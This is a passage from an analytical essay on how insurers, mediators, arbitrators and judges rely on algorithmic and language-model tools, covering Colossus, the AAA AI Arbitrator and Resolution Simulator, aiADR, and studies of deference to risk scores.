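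The regulators found no rule that staff had to settle within a range of the Colossus value, and no institutional underpayment. They had data on nearly two million claims and interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, but they didn't review individual claim files, so they could not say whether any particular claimant had received too little. They thought Allstate's managers should supervise the software more closely. According to CLM, an outlet for claims professionals, the regulators wanted to be sure that Colossus was a guide and not a "controlling factor".

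Allstate agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus. It also agreed not to require staff to settle claims based solely on the program's valuation, and not to reward adjusters or consultants for settling above or below it. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the company would pay $10 million to 45 states. Under the agreement, most of the money was for training examiners to review claims software.

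Romano and Hunter (2012), in *Low Ball*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America, argue that the examination missed the main problem. Romano had been Allstate's leading internal expert on Colossus, and he says the examiners never tried to interview him. He and Hunter describe how an insurer could lower the whole curve by a fifth or leave expensive settlements out of the sample used to update it. An insurer could also influence what adjusters enter. If a radiologist reports a herniated disc but an adjuster with no medical training enters a soft tissue injury, Colossus will produce a much lower figure, and everyone who later follows it will appear to be following the procedure.

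Romano and Hunter quote court records showing that the software's vendor advertised average savings of 19.8 per cent. This is good evidence of why insurers bought the program, but weaker evidence of how Allstate's adjusters used it. Romano and Hunter are consumer advocates, and much of their report describes what an insurer could do. The regulators found no evidence of impropriety in the claims Allstate had selected for tuning the program.

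Override rates can overstate how much adjusters defer to the program, because adjusters also control the data entered. An adjuster who dislikes the program's figure can change the prognosis code and run it again until the figure suits her. Her override rate would be zero, although she had in effect chosen the outcome. Romano and Hunter recommend that regulators make insurers keep every revision of a Colossus evaluation, which would expose these changes.

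Claimants see very little of the process. According to the Michigan Department of Insurance and Financial Services' *Targeted Market Conduct Examination Report of Allstate Property and Casualty Insurance Company* (2014), the vendor's website said that most insurers gave claimants the Colossus evaluation if they asked for it. The department recommended that Allstate do the same. Allstate declined, saying that the evaluation was its work product and that the 2010 agreement didn't require disclosure. A claimant therefore learns that a program may have helped value her injury, but she doesn't learn if someone entered the wrong injury.

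### Language models as mediators

Language models can both work out a proposal and write it. *LLMediator* (2023) describes an early prototype of a chat platform that could use GPT-4 to suggest calmer versions of angry messages, draft messages for a human mediator to send, and potentially intervene in the conversation by itself.

*Robots in the Middle* (2024), from researchers in Montreal and Maastricht, tested the quality of such interventions. The researchers wrote 50 dispute scenarios and had both language models and people choose a type of intervention and write a message for each. Evaluators who did not know which were which rated the models' choice of intervention as good as or better than the human one in 62 per cent of cases, and the models' message in 84 per cent. No real parties were involved, so the study could not show whether parties would accept the interventions.

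Simulations are further still from real parties. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) describes a system in which language models play the disputants too, so researchers can rerun the same dispute with one condition changed, which is impossible with a real divorce. But if a simulated husband gives in to a mediator's proposal, researchers learn only how the model behaves, unless they compare it with real husbands.

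Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, recruited 164 Americans to play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with a language model as the angry buyer. The two sides argued about a refund, the negative reviews they had posted about each other, and apologies. Each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show which mattered most, and could earn a bonus by doing well on them. Sellers had either no mediator, an untrained human mediator recruited online, or an AI mediator.

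In the AI mediator, a small, fast model rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10 after each message, and if the rating was above 7, a larger model wrote a message. Both the human and the AI mediators could see how each side had divided its points. This gave them a large advantage over real mediators, who have to find out what the parties want and may be told something untrue.

The AI mediator suggested trade-offs, such as a refund in return for a withdrawn review, at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell after the AI mediator intervened but not significantly after a human did. Another language model scored those emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's. Where the two sides cared about different things, sellers did better with the AI mediator than with a human one. The two sides'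 combined points were also higher with the AI mediator, but that difference was just short of statistical significance.

It is less clear whether the AI mediator helped people to settle. The talks failed in 47 per cent of disputes with the AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human mediator. With only about 50 disputes in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between AI and human mediators runs from 8 points in favour of the humans to 30 points in favour of the AI. The human mediators were also novices, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional mediators, as Hale and Gratch acknowledge.

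The experiment also does not measure deference. Hale and Gratch report whether the parties reached a deal and what it was worth to them, but not whether it was the deal the mediator had suggested. A seller who took the mediator's package without thinking and a seller who used it to find a better one would both count as successes.

### Mediators who see a machine's proposal

None of the studies above measures how far a human mediator's proposal moves after she has seen a machine's.

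The nearest evidence is an earlier experiment that Hale and Gratch describe, with human mediators and disputants. The researchers compared each mediator's actions with a language model's suggestions, and mediators whose actions matched the suggestions more closely got better outcomes. The model seems to have produced its suggestions afterwards, in which case this is unaided agreement, the A0 of the switching-share formula. The result suggests that the model's advice might be worth having, but good mediators may simply have done what the model would also have recommended. The experiment can't show whether a mediator would change her mind on seeing the advice.

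In other systems the mediator does see the output. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a program that prepares a report for a human mediator to review before the joint session. Its ethics statement lists over-reliance on summaries that misrepresent a party's interests as a foreseeable risk. If the report on the construction dispute listed money as the contractor's only interest, the mediator might never ask whether the contractor wanted the subcontractor on its next site. Neither an override rate nor a weight on advice would detect the problem, because no figure would have changed.

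Insurance adjusters see a machine's figure every day, but they are a poor substitute for mediators in studying how mediators respond to these tools. An adjuster works for the company that will pay the claim, whereas a mediator has no stake in the amount and can't settle the case alone. A mediator may also have more reason to follow the machine, because its figure can look more neutral to the parties than her own.

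A mediation centre could fill the gap by recording its mediators' proposals before and after they see the machine's figure. Recording the final settlements as well would show how much of the machine's influence reached the parties.

### Correcting expectations or anchoring them

The usual argument for giving parties a prediction is that both sides are too confident. In the first round of the Mexican experiment, workers put their chance of winning at 79 per cent on average, while the calculator's estimate was 41 per cent. Employers' lawyers put their own side's chance at 68 per cent, so the two sides' estimates added up to 147 per cent, when their actual chances can't total more than 100.

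This kind of optimism can make settlement impossible. Suppose a worker would collect 100,000 pesos if she won and nothing if she lost. She expects 79,000 from continuing the case, while the employer's lawyer, who gives her a 32 per cent chance of winning, expects the employer to pay 32,000. No sum satisfies both sides unless settling would save them at least 47,000 between them. If both believed the calculator, each would expect a payment of 41,000, and even a small saving in time or costs would make a deal possible.

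The rise in settlements fits this explanation, but the evidence on what people believed is weaker. The best measurements come from the workers who had not yet sued. They initially gave themselves an 89 per cent chance of winning, and after seeing the prediction they lowered it by only 6 points on average. If the calculator had put their chance at about 40 per cent, as it did for workers in the first round, they moved about 6/49 of the way towards its prediction, a weight on advice of 0.12. Seventy per cent of them did not lower their estimate at all. Either a few people changed their minds enough to settle, or the printout also encouraged settlement in a way that the question about winning didn't capture, for instance by showing how little workers tend to collect.

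The rival explanation is anchoring, meaning that the parties may have settled near the printed figure merely because they saw it. Sadka and colleagues tested for this by comparing settlements with the calculator's predicted settlement amount. Among parties who had seen the prediction, 29 per cent of settlements were within 25 per cent of it, against 24 per cent in the control group. They conclude that the parties used the figure only as a guide for the start of bargaining.

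This rules out mass copying. It is less sensitive to milder anchoring, because a settlement that moved from twice the prediction to one and a half times would be outside the band either way. The two groups of settlements also contain different kinds of case, because the prediction led to settlements in some cases that would not otherwise have settled.

In the first round, both sides received the same printout with all five endings. After court conciliators asked for changes, each side at a first hearing got its own version. The worker's showed how often workers collected nothing, and the employer's showed the average amount that successful workers collected. Both figures were true, but each side saw the one most likely to make it settle. Settlements rose about as much with the full printout as with the selective ones, so the selection doesn't seem to explain the increase. Still, the owner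 of a commercial tool who is paid per settlement would have an obvious reason to present figures this way.

An accurate prediction of the court outcome can also lead a party to accept too little. Workers in the historical cases collected, on average, about half of their legal minimum entitlement, partly because employers hid assets or paid wages in cash. A calculator trained on those cases builds that shortfall into its predictions. Sadka and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that workers must decide within the system that exists. That seems right for a worker deciding whether to take an offer this week, but it is less convincing if employers and conciliators come to treat the predicted figure as the standard for every settlement.

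Results years later suggest that the typical worker gained. Cases with a prediction ended in settlement about 6.5 percentage points more often and in a judgment against the worker about 7 points less often, so many of the extra settlements probably went to workers who would otherwise have got nothing. Average recoveries, adjusted for delay, did not change significantly, but in an analysis that gives more weight to small sums, they rose for workers who were present. Very low and very high recoveries both became less common. Some workers with strong cases, such as those with a good witness whom the initial filing did not mention, may have settled for less than they would have won.

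The evidence from Mexico gives little reason to think that people without lawyers are the most exposed to anchoring, even though nobody tells them when their case is better than average. Lawyers were not much of a safeguard there, because they were as overconfident as the workers they represented and apparently did not tell them the prediction. Workers who had not yet sued, whom the researchers approached before they had hired a lawyer, hardly moved towards the calculator's figure.

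Those workers already had a firm opinion, though. Anchoring is most likely when people have no earlier estimate for amica's suggestion to correct. Somebody dividing a house and a pension for the first time, for example, may have no idea what a court would do.

An operator could measure how much a suggested figure influences settlements without showing anyone a figure it believed to be wrong. Suppose a tool estimates that one partner should get 50 per cent of the property, give or take 5. The operator could recruit couples who consent to a trial, show some of them 48 per cent and others 52, and compare what they agreed. A difference of 4 points between the groups would mean that the couples were following the figure completely. If there were no difference, they must have been deciding on some other basis.

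## Systems that draft the award

A firm can't disregard a signed award the way a couple can disregard the percentage that amica suggests, so it matters more how software drafts an award and what the arbitrator does with the draft. The best-documented system of this kind is the AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system became available on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction cases that the arbitrator decides from documents alone, without a hearing.

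### From filing to signature

Suppose the subcontractor in the construction dispute wants to use the AI Arbitrator to claim its 60,000 dollars. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, set out the procedure. The subcontractor files a short account of the dispute, the sum it wants and the arbitration agreement, and pays 2,500 dollars. The contractor then has ten business days to agree to the procedure, since an old arbitration clause doesn't by itself commit either firm to it. If the contractor refuses, the subcontractor gets its money back, and if their contract already provides for AAA arbitration, the case goes ahead under the ordinary rules.

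By opting in, the two firms consent to have the AI Arbitrator make a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the version in force at the launch, lacks the words about revising. Another rule in both versions allows the arbitrator to rewrite any part of the draft, so the amendment gave her no new power, but it gave the parties a better description of what they were agreeing to. "Preliminary decision" is still hard to reconcile with the Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, which states that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own".

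The two sides then take turns to file arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software and the human arbitrator use only what is in these submissions. If the subcontractor attached the site diary to its opening claim, it has to file the diary again at this stage for it to count.

| Stage | Business days allowed |
|---|---|
| Contractor agrees to the procedure and may respond | 10 |
| Subcontractor's submission | 10 |
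| Contractor's submission | 10 |
| Subcontractor's reply | 10 |
| Parties comment on the software's summaries | the rules set no number |
| Signed award | 5 |

A counterclaim costs another 2,500 dollars and adds ten days for one more reply. Each party can also ask for five extra days at each submission stage.

The software summarises the claims, exhibits and authorities, and the parties correct the summaries of their own material. It then summarises the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties can comment on this summary. After that, they see nothing more until the signed award. On the American Arbitration Association's account, the software next prepares the key issues for the human arbitrator, who can edit them. The software analyses each issue, and she can comment on the analysis. Finally, it drafts an award that gives brief reasons and covers any damages and lawyers'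 fees and the division of costs. She can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before she signs it. The parties then have ten business days to ask her to correct typing or arithmetic errors, but she can't reopen her decision on the claim.

The AAA calls the parties the "first level of human oversight". According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), this appeals to parties because they often feel that a judge or arbitrator didn't understand their evidence, and here they can check. They can catch mistakes in the software's summary but not in its later analysis, which they never see. If the summary leaves out the diary page on which the site manager orders the extra work, the subcontractor will probably notice. If the summary includes the page but the analysis wrongly concludes that the manager had no authority to give orders, only the arbitrator can catch the error. The check also depends on the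 parties taking part. If the contractor agrees to the procedure and then files nothing, the case continues with nobody on its side correcting anything.

The parties can also agree at the start that the award will be advisory rather than binding. The software and the arbitrator do the same work, but neither side can cite the award in another case or, unless both agree, enter it as a court judgment.

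### When the human arbitrator joins the case

Published accounts disagree about when the human arbitrator joins the case. In Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the software appoints her after the parties have commented on its summaries of the case. According to National Law Review, she joins earlier, after the parties confirm a checklist of possible conflicts of interest and before the software summarises the case. The American Arbitration Association may have caused some of the confusion, because its October 2025 *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* listed four steps and included the human only in the last, after the draft award.

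The rules don't specify when the arbitrator is appointed. But the current product page describes the arbitrator editing the issues before the software analyses them, so she must be appointed before there is any draft. It is less certain whether she is appointed before or after the parties comment, but before is more plausible because the award is due five business days after the time for comments ends. If she were appointed within those five days, she would also have to use them to disclose her connections to the parties, wait for any objection, read the file and finish the award. The AAA can extend the deadline only in "unusual and exceptional circumstances".

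The order of these steps affects how independent the arbitrator's judgment can be. Settling the list of issues before she reads any analysis gives her a reason to open the file and form a view. If she instead starts from a finished draft awarding 20,000 dollars, that figure could anchor her before she makes her own estimate.

The AI Arbitrator also chooses, from the AAA's national roster, the arbitrator who will review its work. The rules don't explain how it chooses. Nothing suggests that the software favours arbitrators who approve its drafts, but an institution that kept records of past edits could easily build a selection tool that did so by accident, for example by preferring arbitrators who finish on time. The parties have some protection, because if one of them objects to the arbitrator for bias or lack of diligence, the AAA removes her, apparently without first deciding whether the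 objection is justified. The software then selects a replacement.

The product page names 17 arbitrators on its panel. If a group of about that size handles most of the cases, each arbitrator will see the software's drafts often. In Raji and Liu's model, a person who ignores a tool when it appears occasionally may follow it once it appears in most cases, so these arbitrators' behavior in their first few cases may be a poor guide to their behavior after fifty.

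### Learning from 1,500 awards

The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) describes how the association built its AI arbitrator with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. The two organisations trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. It uses a library of prompts, which are prepared instructions for its legal tasks. Construction lawyers and AAA arbitrators tested each phase and gave feedback.

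The announcement doesn't specify what "trained" means. The developers may have adjusted a language model's internal weights until it wrote more like the arbitrators, or they may have given an unchanged model instructions and worked examples. Arbitrators can read instructions and object to them, but they can only test the effects of a change in the weights.

The use of awards as training material is also open to question. Mondaq points out that awards are generally confidential and that the AAA seems to regard its own use of them as exempt. The AAA says its training method protects confidentiality.

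According to the announcement, the AAA will benchmark the drafts to keep them in line with expert human judgment. Measuring agreement with arbitrators is sensible, but a system that reproduces their mistakes will score higher than one that corrects them.

A useful benchmark would test the system on cases that were not used to develop it, starting from the parties' original case documents. An award contains only the facts the arbitrator selected, so a test that supplies just those facts leaves out the hardest part of the job, which is finding the relevant evidence, such as a page in a site diary. The AAA's launch announcements and product page give no results from a test of this kind.

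They also don't report how stable the drafts are. A tester could run one file ten times, then change the order of the exhibits or swap the names of the firms, none of which should affect the result. In the construction dispute the award is either 60,000 or 20,000 dollars, so if one run in ten came out the other way, the award would differ by 40,000 dollars by chance in a tenth of such cases. Human arbitrators are inconsistent too, and probably more so than is apparent from their awards, but consistency is easier to test in software because a party can't ask an arbitrator to decide the same case ten times.

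Past awards also leave out some of the arbitrators' motives, and training a system on more awards would not supply them. An arbitrator who feels sorry for a subcontractor close to bankruptcy may read the contract generously, but she is unlikely to mention her sympathy in the award. The training data then contains the generous reading but not the motive. A system trained on it might ignore hardship altogether, which some parties would welcome, or it might read contracts generously for firms that are in no trouble.

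Disputes that turn on credibility can remain even when cases are restricted to documents only, although Mayer Brown's account suggests that the restriction removes them. The restriction removes live testimony, but the contractor can still file a written statement in which the site manager denies ordering the work, and the subcontractor can file a diary page recording that he ordered it. Someone then has to decide which document to believe without being able to question the site manager. Any arbitration on paper has this weakness, but in ordinary documents-only arbitration a person reads both documents before anyone has proposed an answer.

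### The AAA's figures

The AAA claims that the AI Arbitrator cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent and produces a result 20 to 25 per cent sooner. These are the institution's own early figures and call for some caution. On 13 October 2025, three weeks before anyone could file a case, the AAA attributed a time saving of 20 to 25 per cent and a cost saving of "35% or greater" to early testing. The current product page describes the same numbers as early results from the AI Arbitrator. Either the results of real cases have matched the tests very closely, or the AAA is still using the test figures.

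It isn't clear what the 35 to 45 per cent is a percentage of. If it refers only to what a claimant pays the AAA, a fee of 2,500 dollars implies an ordinary price of roughly 3,850 to 4,550. If it includes the parties' lawyers, the saving in dollars is much larger. In the construction dispute, a saving of 40 per cent would cut each firm's costs from 8,000 dollars to 4,800, and the range of settlements that leave both firms better off would narrow from 36,000–52,000 dollars to 39,200–48,800. Cheaper arbitration helps a firm that otherwise couldn't afford to claim, but it also gives both sides less reason to settle.

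Unless the AAA has tightened the parties' deadlines, most of the time saved has to come from the arbitrator's reading, thinking and writing. The stages with fixed deadlines add up to 45 business days, of which 40 are allotted to the parties, who still have to write their submissions. If a typical case takes 45 days and that is 20 to 25 per cent faster than before, the same case would previously have taken 56 to 60 days, or 11 to 15 days longer. It is reasonable to have a machine write up a conclusion the arbitrator has already reached, but some arbitrators discover that a conclusion is wrong only when they try to write the reasons for it.

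The fee raises a similar problem. The $2,500 covers both the AAA's administration and the arbitrator's pay, and the rules don't give the split. If $1,500 goes to an arbitrator who normally charges $400 an hour, she is working below her usual rate after three hours and 45 minutes. The fee is the same whether the file has 30 pages or 3,000. The AAA has told arbitrators that the system increases "the speed and volume of cases" and so could bring them more work. That is probably true, but it rewards arbitrators for getting through many cases quickly.

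The rules, the launch announcements and the product page omit three figures that would help to answer these worries: how many cases the AI Arbitrator has handled, how long arbitrators spend on each, and how often they change the outcome. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the AAA has published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft. It also reports that the AAA does train arbitrators to review the software's analyses and, in separate guidance, tells those who use AI on their own initiative to check outputs against primary sources.

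A party that suspects its arbitrator signed the draft award without reading it would struggle to prove it. By using the rules, the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff to testify, and not to hold them liable for anything connected with the case. They can ask for copies of the documents on the platform, but the AAA decides which ones are confidential, and according to the product page, parties will not be shown the draft award.

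The AAA could use the switching-share formula to measure deference itself at little cost. It has old construction awards that arbitrators wrote without the software. Running the AI Arbitrator on some of those files, leaving out any it was trained on, would show how often the software and an unaided arbitrator agree. The AAA's platform presumably also holds the drafts and signed awards in the new cases. If the software matched the unaided arbitrators on the main question in 75 per cent of old cases, and arbitrators who saw a draft signed the same answer in 90 per cent of new ones, the switching share would be (0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or 60 per cent. The comparison would be rough, since parties who opt in may bring simpler cases, which would raise agreement without any deference.

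Comparing the last draft with the signed award would also miss changes that an arbitrator makes earlier, much as override rates miss the codes that adjusters change in Colossus. For example, she may add "Did the site manager order the extra work?" to the list of issues and then sign the resulting draft unchanged. To capture the effect of her edit, the platform would have to generate a second draft from the unedited list and keep it hidden until the case was over.

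### Moving beyond construction

In October 2025 the AAA answered "Not yet" to the question of whether the system suited complex or subjective cases. In February 2026, Akin's *International Arbitration* still described it as available only for low-value, documents-only construction cases, with an expansion planned for that year. The product page now offers it for commercial cases as well, but still only for disputes with two parties and no hearing. The AAA has said it expects to address disputes with several parties and cross-border elements in later phases.

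Commercial cases range from an unpaid invoice to a claim that the seller of a business misrepresented its profits. The 1,500 awards in the original announcement all came from construction, where the same questions about extra work, delay and defects recur. The product page advertises savings for both construction and commercial cases, but according to answers further down the page, the early results came only from construction disputes. The system may well be good at invoice disputes, but that would not show how it handles claims of misrepresentation.

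The rules set no upper limit on the sum in dispute. A claim for $2 million would cost the claimant the same $2,500 to file as a claim for $20,000, and the arbitrator would have the same five days. The AAA can remove a case that doesn't fit the platform, and so can the parties if they agree, but somebody has to recognise the problem early enough.

### One engine in two roles

On 4 March 2026 the AAA announced the Resolution Simulator, a second product built on the same system. It "uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator" (American Arbitration Association, 2026), but it works for one party. In January, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026) had mentioned that the AAA was exploring a similar workflow to help parties evaluate their cases early.

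A user of the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator uploads both sides' arguments, checks the software's list of issues and its summaries, and receives an analysis and a simulated decision. The association's *Resolution Simulator Powered by the AI Arbitrator* (2026) states that no human arbitrator reviews or edits the result. Its product page, *Resolution Simulator*, gave August as the launch date for commercial and construction disputes decided on documents, excluding international disputes and disputes between healthcare providers and those who pay them.

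In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* warned against confusing the two tools, explaining that one supports a process that resolves the dispute while the other supports one party's strategy. This distinction is right as a matter of legal effect, but the reasoning is the same in both tools and only the procedure around the software differs.

This creates a problem because a party can use the simulator to test privately roughly how the software would respond to different versions of its argument, which it couldn't do with a human arbitrator. Suppose the result in a finely balanced case depends partly on wording, and half of all reasonable versions of the subcontractor's brief would win. If the subcontractor files its first draft, it has a 50 per cent chance. If it first tries five unrelated versions in the simulator, the chance that at least one wins is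 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent, and it can file that one.

The advantage would be smaller in practice, because the subcontractor has to guess what the contractor will argue, and a version of the brief that won in the simulator may have won by chance. The arbitrator might also see through a brief written to please the software. Lawyers already rehearse arguments on colleagues and general-purpose AI models, which is generally considered fair, but they don't rehearse on the system that will draft the award. The AAA's product page describes the simulator as useful "before, during, or outside" binding arbitration, and mentions neither a limit on runs nor a duty to tell the other side. The simplest remedies would be to offer the simulator to both parties once either has used it, or to bar them from taking the same dispute to the AI Arbitrator afterwards.

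Because the simulator shares an engine with the AI Arbitrator, it will predict AI-led awards extremely well if arbitrators nearly always sign the drafts. It could do this even if it is mediocre at deciding construction disputes. If both systems missed the same diary page, for example, a firm that settled for 20,000 dollars as a result would have relied on an accurate prediction of a wrong award. To find out whether the simulator decides construction disputes well, somebody would have to compare its decisions with awards by arbitrators who had seen no draft.

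### A machine's decision for a human to confirm

ADR Chambers (2026), an arbitration and mediation provider in Toronto, has since described a larger role for AI. On 4 August 2026 it announced aiADR, a platform for disputes over small sums. The software identifies the issues, makes findings of law and fact, and "reaches a decision". A human arbitrator then reviews the award to confirm that the reasoning is sound before the parties receive it. The fee is fixed, and the process takes less than two months.

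The company's president, Allan Stitt, said it had familiarised the system with Canadian case law and taught it how to make fair decisions and "how not to hallucinate". The announcement gives no test results to support these claims.

The steps resemble the AAA's, but the human's task sounds narrower. An AAA arbitrator can edit the issues before the software analyses them and can rewrite the whole draft. The announcement of aiADR doesn't mention any human involvement before the review, or explain what happens if the reviewer finds the reasoning sound but would have decided the other way. That will happen in close cases. If the site diary is ambiguous, two careful arbitrators could write equally sound awards, one for 60,000 dollars and one for 20,000. A reviewer who looks only for faulty reasoning would approve either, and one party would be 40,000 dollars worse off because of a choice that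 only the software had made.

Reviewing the reasoning also catches fewer mistakes than reviewing the case. An award that never mentions the diary can still be coherent: the subcontractor had to prove that somebody ordered the work, it produced no written order, so the claim fails. A reviewer would notice the omission only by reading the exhibits.

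## How far arbitrators and judges follow a machine's recommendation

Nobody outside the institutions knows how often arbitrators who review a machine's draft open the exhibits or change the result. Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which arbitrators decided a case after seeing a machine's recommendation. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators has warned against "cognitive inertia" and "affirmational authority bias", according to Legal Futures' *Arbitrators who use AI warned against "cognitive inertia"*, but the warning doesn't show how common these problems are.

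Each kind of indirect evidence has a different gap. Researchers have tested arbitrators' judgment, but without giving them a machine's advice. Economists and statisticians have studied how real judges respond to a machine's advice, but the advice was a risk score for a criminal defendant. Two recent experiments gave people a language model to help with legal decisions, but one did not record whether the judges adopted the model's conclusions, and the other tested law students.

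### Arbitrators without a machine

*Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* (2017), by Franck, van Aaken and colleagues, reported the first experiments on how international arbitrators decide cases. The arbitrators often relied on intuition and impression instead of full deliberation. Like judges, they were prone to anchoring, and the wording of a problem and overconfidence also influenced them. They performed at least as well as national judges had in earlier research.

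In *Are Arbitrators Human?*, Helm, Wistrich and Rachlinski (2016) tested elite commercial arbitrators. According to Indisputably's *Article Asks Whether Arbitrators are Human*, the arbitrators performed about the same as judges and made three of the same cognitive errors. Judges can therefore reasonably stand in for arbitrators when the question is how arbitrators think, but not when it is how their pay, appointment or accountability affects them.

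The anchoring result makes it likely that a draft award of 20,000 dollars would move an arbitrator's own estimate towards 20,000. It is a poor guide to how far the estimate would move, because an anchor can work even when the number has nothing to do with the case, whereas a draft award contains reasons and evidence that may also persuade her.

An arbitrator might not settle on a figure halfway between her own and the one in a machine's draft. Franck and colleagues found evidence against the common claim among lawyers that arbitrators "split the baby", meaning that they award something between what the two sides want. An arbitrator who leaned towards 60,000 dollars and then read a draft for 20,000 might keep her view or abandon it, and you couldn't tell from the average of many arbitrators' awards which of these each had done.

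An older experiment shows a way to test how far arbitrators follow a machine's recommendation. In *Do Cognitive Biases Affect Adjudication?* (2008), labour arbitrators decided four cases about employees disciplined or dismissed after a conflict between work and family. The researchers randomly varied the employee's gender and one other characteristic. They found little direct gender bias, but the arbitrators were biased against single parents, and against employees caring for elderly relatives compared with those caring for children.

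Researchers could vary a machine's draft in the same way, by giving arbitrators identical papers from the construction dispute and randomly attaching a draft awarding 20,000 dollars, a draft awarding 60,000, or no draft. Suppose 50 per cent of arbitrators awarded 60,000 without a draft, 80 per cent with the higher draft and 20 per cent with the lower one. The switching share would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 60 per cent, for each draft. Since the two drafts can't both be right, at least one group would have moved towards a wrong answer.

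### Judges and risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. One widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment, combines nine factors in a simple formula. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these scores and similar ones for sentencing.

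The best evidence comes from the first randomised trial in a real court. Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed its sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but their decisions were no more or less accurate about who would reoffend than decisions in the control group, where judges did not see the score.

Whether 70 per cent agreement shows deference depends on how often the judges would have agreed with the score unaided. The switching share is only 14 per cent if they would have agreed 65 per cent of the time, but 50 per cent if they would have agreed 40 per cent of the time. The unchanged error rates don't show whether the judges deferred either, because the score might have changed very few decisions, or it might have corrected some errors and caused as many new ones.

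The judges also had good reason to be wary of this score, so those who overrode it were not necessarily being stubborn. Ben-Michael and his colleagues compared its recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen it, and found more mistakes in the recommendations. In particular, the score recommended cash bail too often.

This is the Dane County experiment that Raji and Liu criticise. They say one judge decided the cases. A sample of 1,891 is large enough to measure one judge's habits well, but another judge might respond quite differently.

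Laboratory experiments also suggest that scores have a modest influence. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. That is a share of all cases, including the many in which the person and the algorithm would already have agreed. If they agreed at first in 70 per cent of cases, and every change was towards the algorithm, people switched in 7 of every 30 cases where they disagreed, or about 23 per cent. In another experiment, people who received advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but still much less accurately than the algorithm, whose predictions they could have copied.

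Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often overrode its recommendations and that its influence shrank over the years. People who worry about automation bias would expect the opposite. The judges may have returned to their old habits, so the decline doesn't necessarily show that they had become better at spotting the score's mistakes.

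Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias in the courts. That is a fair reading of the evidence on risk scores, though a judge can override a score often and still defer to it in many of the cases where she would otherwise have decided differently. The conclusion is much less secure for language models. Most of the tools studied are old statistical formulas that produce a number or a category, which judges may find easier to ignore than several pages of legal reasoning.

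### Selective following

In Virginia, judges followed the score more for some offenders than for others, which an average override rate would not show. Age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from it. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while race was associated with longer sentences for Black offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the longer sentences may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group.

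Some of these departures may have been legitimate. A sentence also serves to punish and deter, so a judge can accept that an offender is unlikely to reoffend and still imprison him because the crime was serious. She overrides the score without disagreeing with it, because the risk of reoffending is only one of the things she has to consider. A draft award, by contrast, covers the same question the arbitrator has to decide, so an arbitrator who overrides it nearly always disagrees with it.

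Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied whether judges improved bail decisions by overriding an algorithm's recommendations. Some of the 62 judges in the sample outperformed the algorithm, and others did worse. The researchers also collected details in the case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. The judges who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address was a poor predictor of misconduct.

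Both groups of judges could see information that the algorithm couldn't, but only the successful judges picked out the details that mattered. When the researchers added this extra information to a model of the judges' decisions, its predictions improved for the successful judges and worsened for the others, which suggests that the others reacted to the information inconsistently. The finding is tentative because it is based on only 62 judges.

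Overriding a machine often does harm because, on yes-or-no questions, it improves accuracy only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases and a judge overrides it in 20 chosen at random. On average, she spoils 16 right answers and corrects 4 wrong ones, which leaves 68 right answers instead of 80. To break even, she has to pick cases in which the machine's error rate is 50 per cent, two and a half times its overall rate. If the machine were right in 95 of 100 cases, the error rate in the cases she picked would have to be ten times its overall rate. Greater accuracy therefore makes the reviewer's job harder in this respect, even though fewer answers need correcting.

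Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges in American bail cases gave too much weight to the current charge, which may explain some bad overrides. The judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants if the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous if it was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions would have done better than the judges at reducing crime, probably because such a model learns their general habits but not their inconsistencies from one case to the next.

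The AAA's system may benefit from the same effect, because the association developed it using more than 1,500 past construction awards. It could be more consistent than the arbitrators who wrote them, in which case some of a reviewing arbitrator's changes would reintroduce inconsistency. But it would probably repeat any mistakes those original arbitrators shared.

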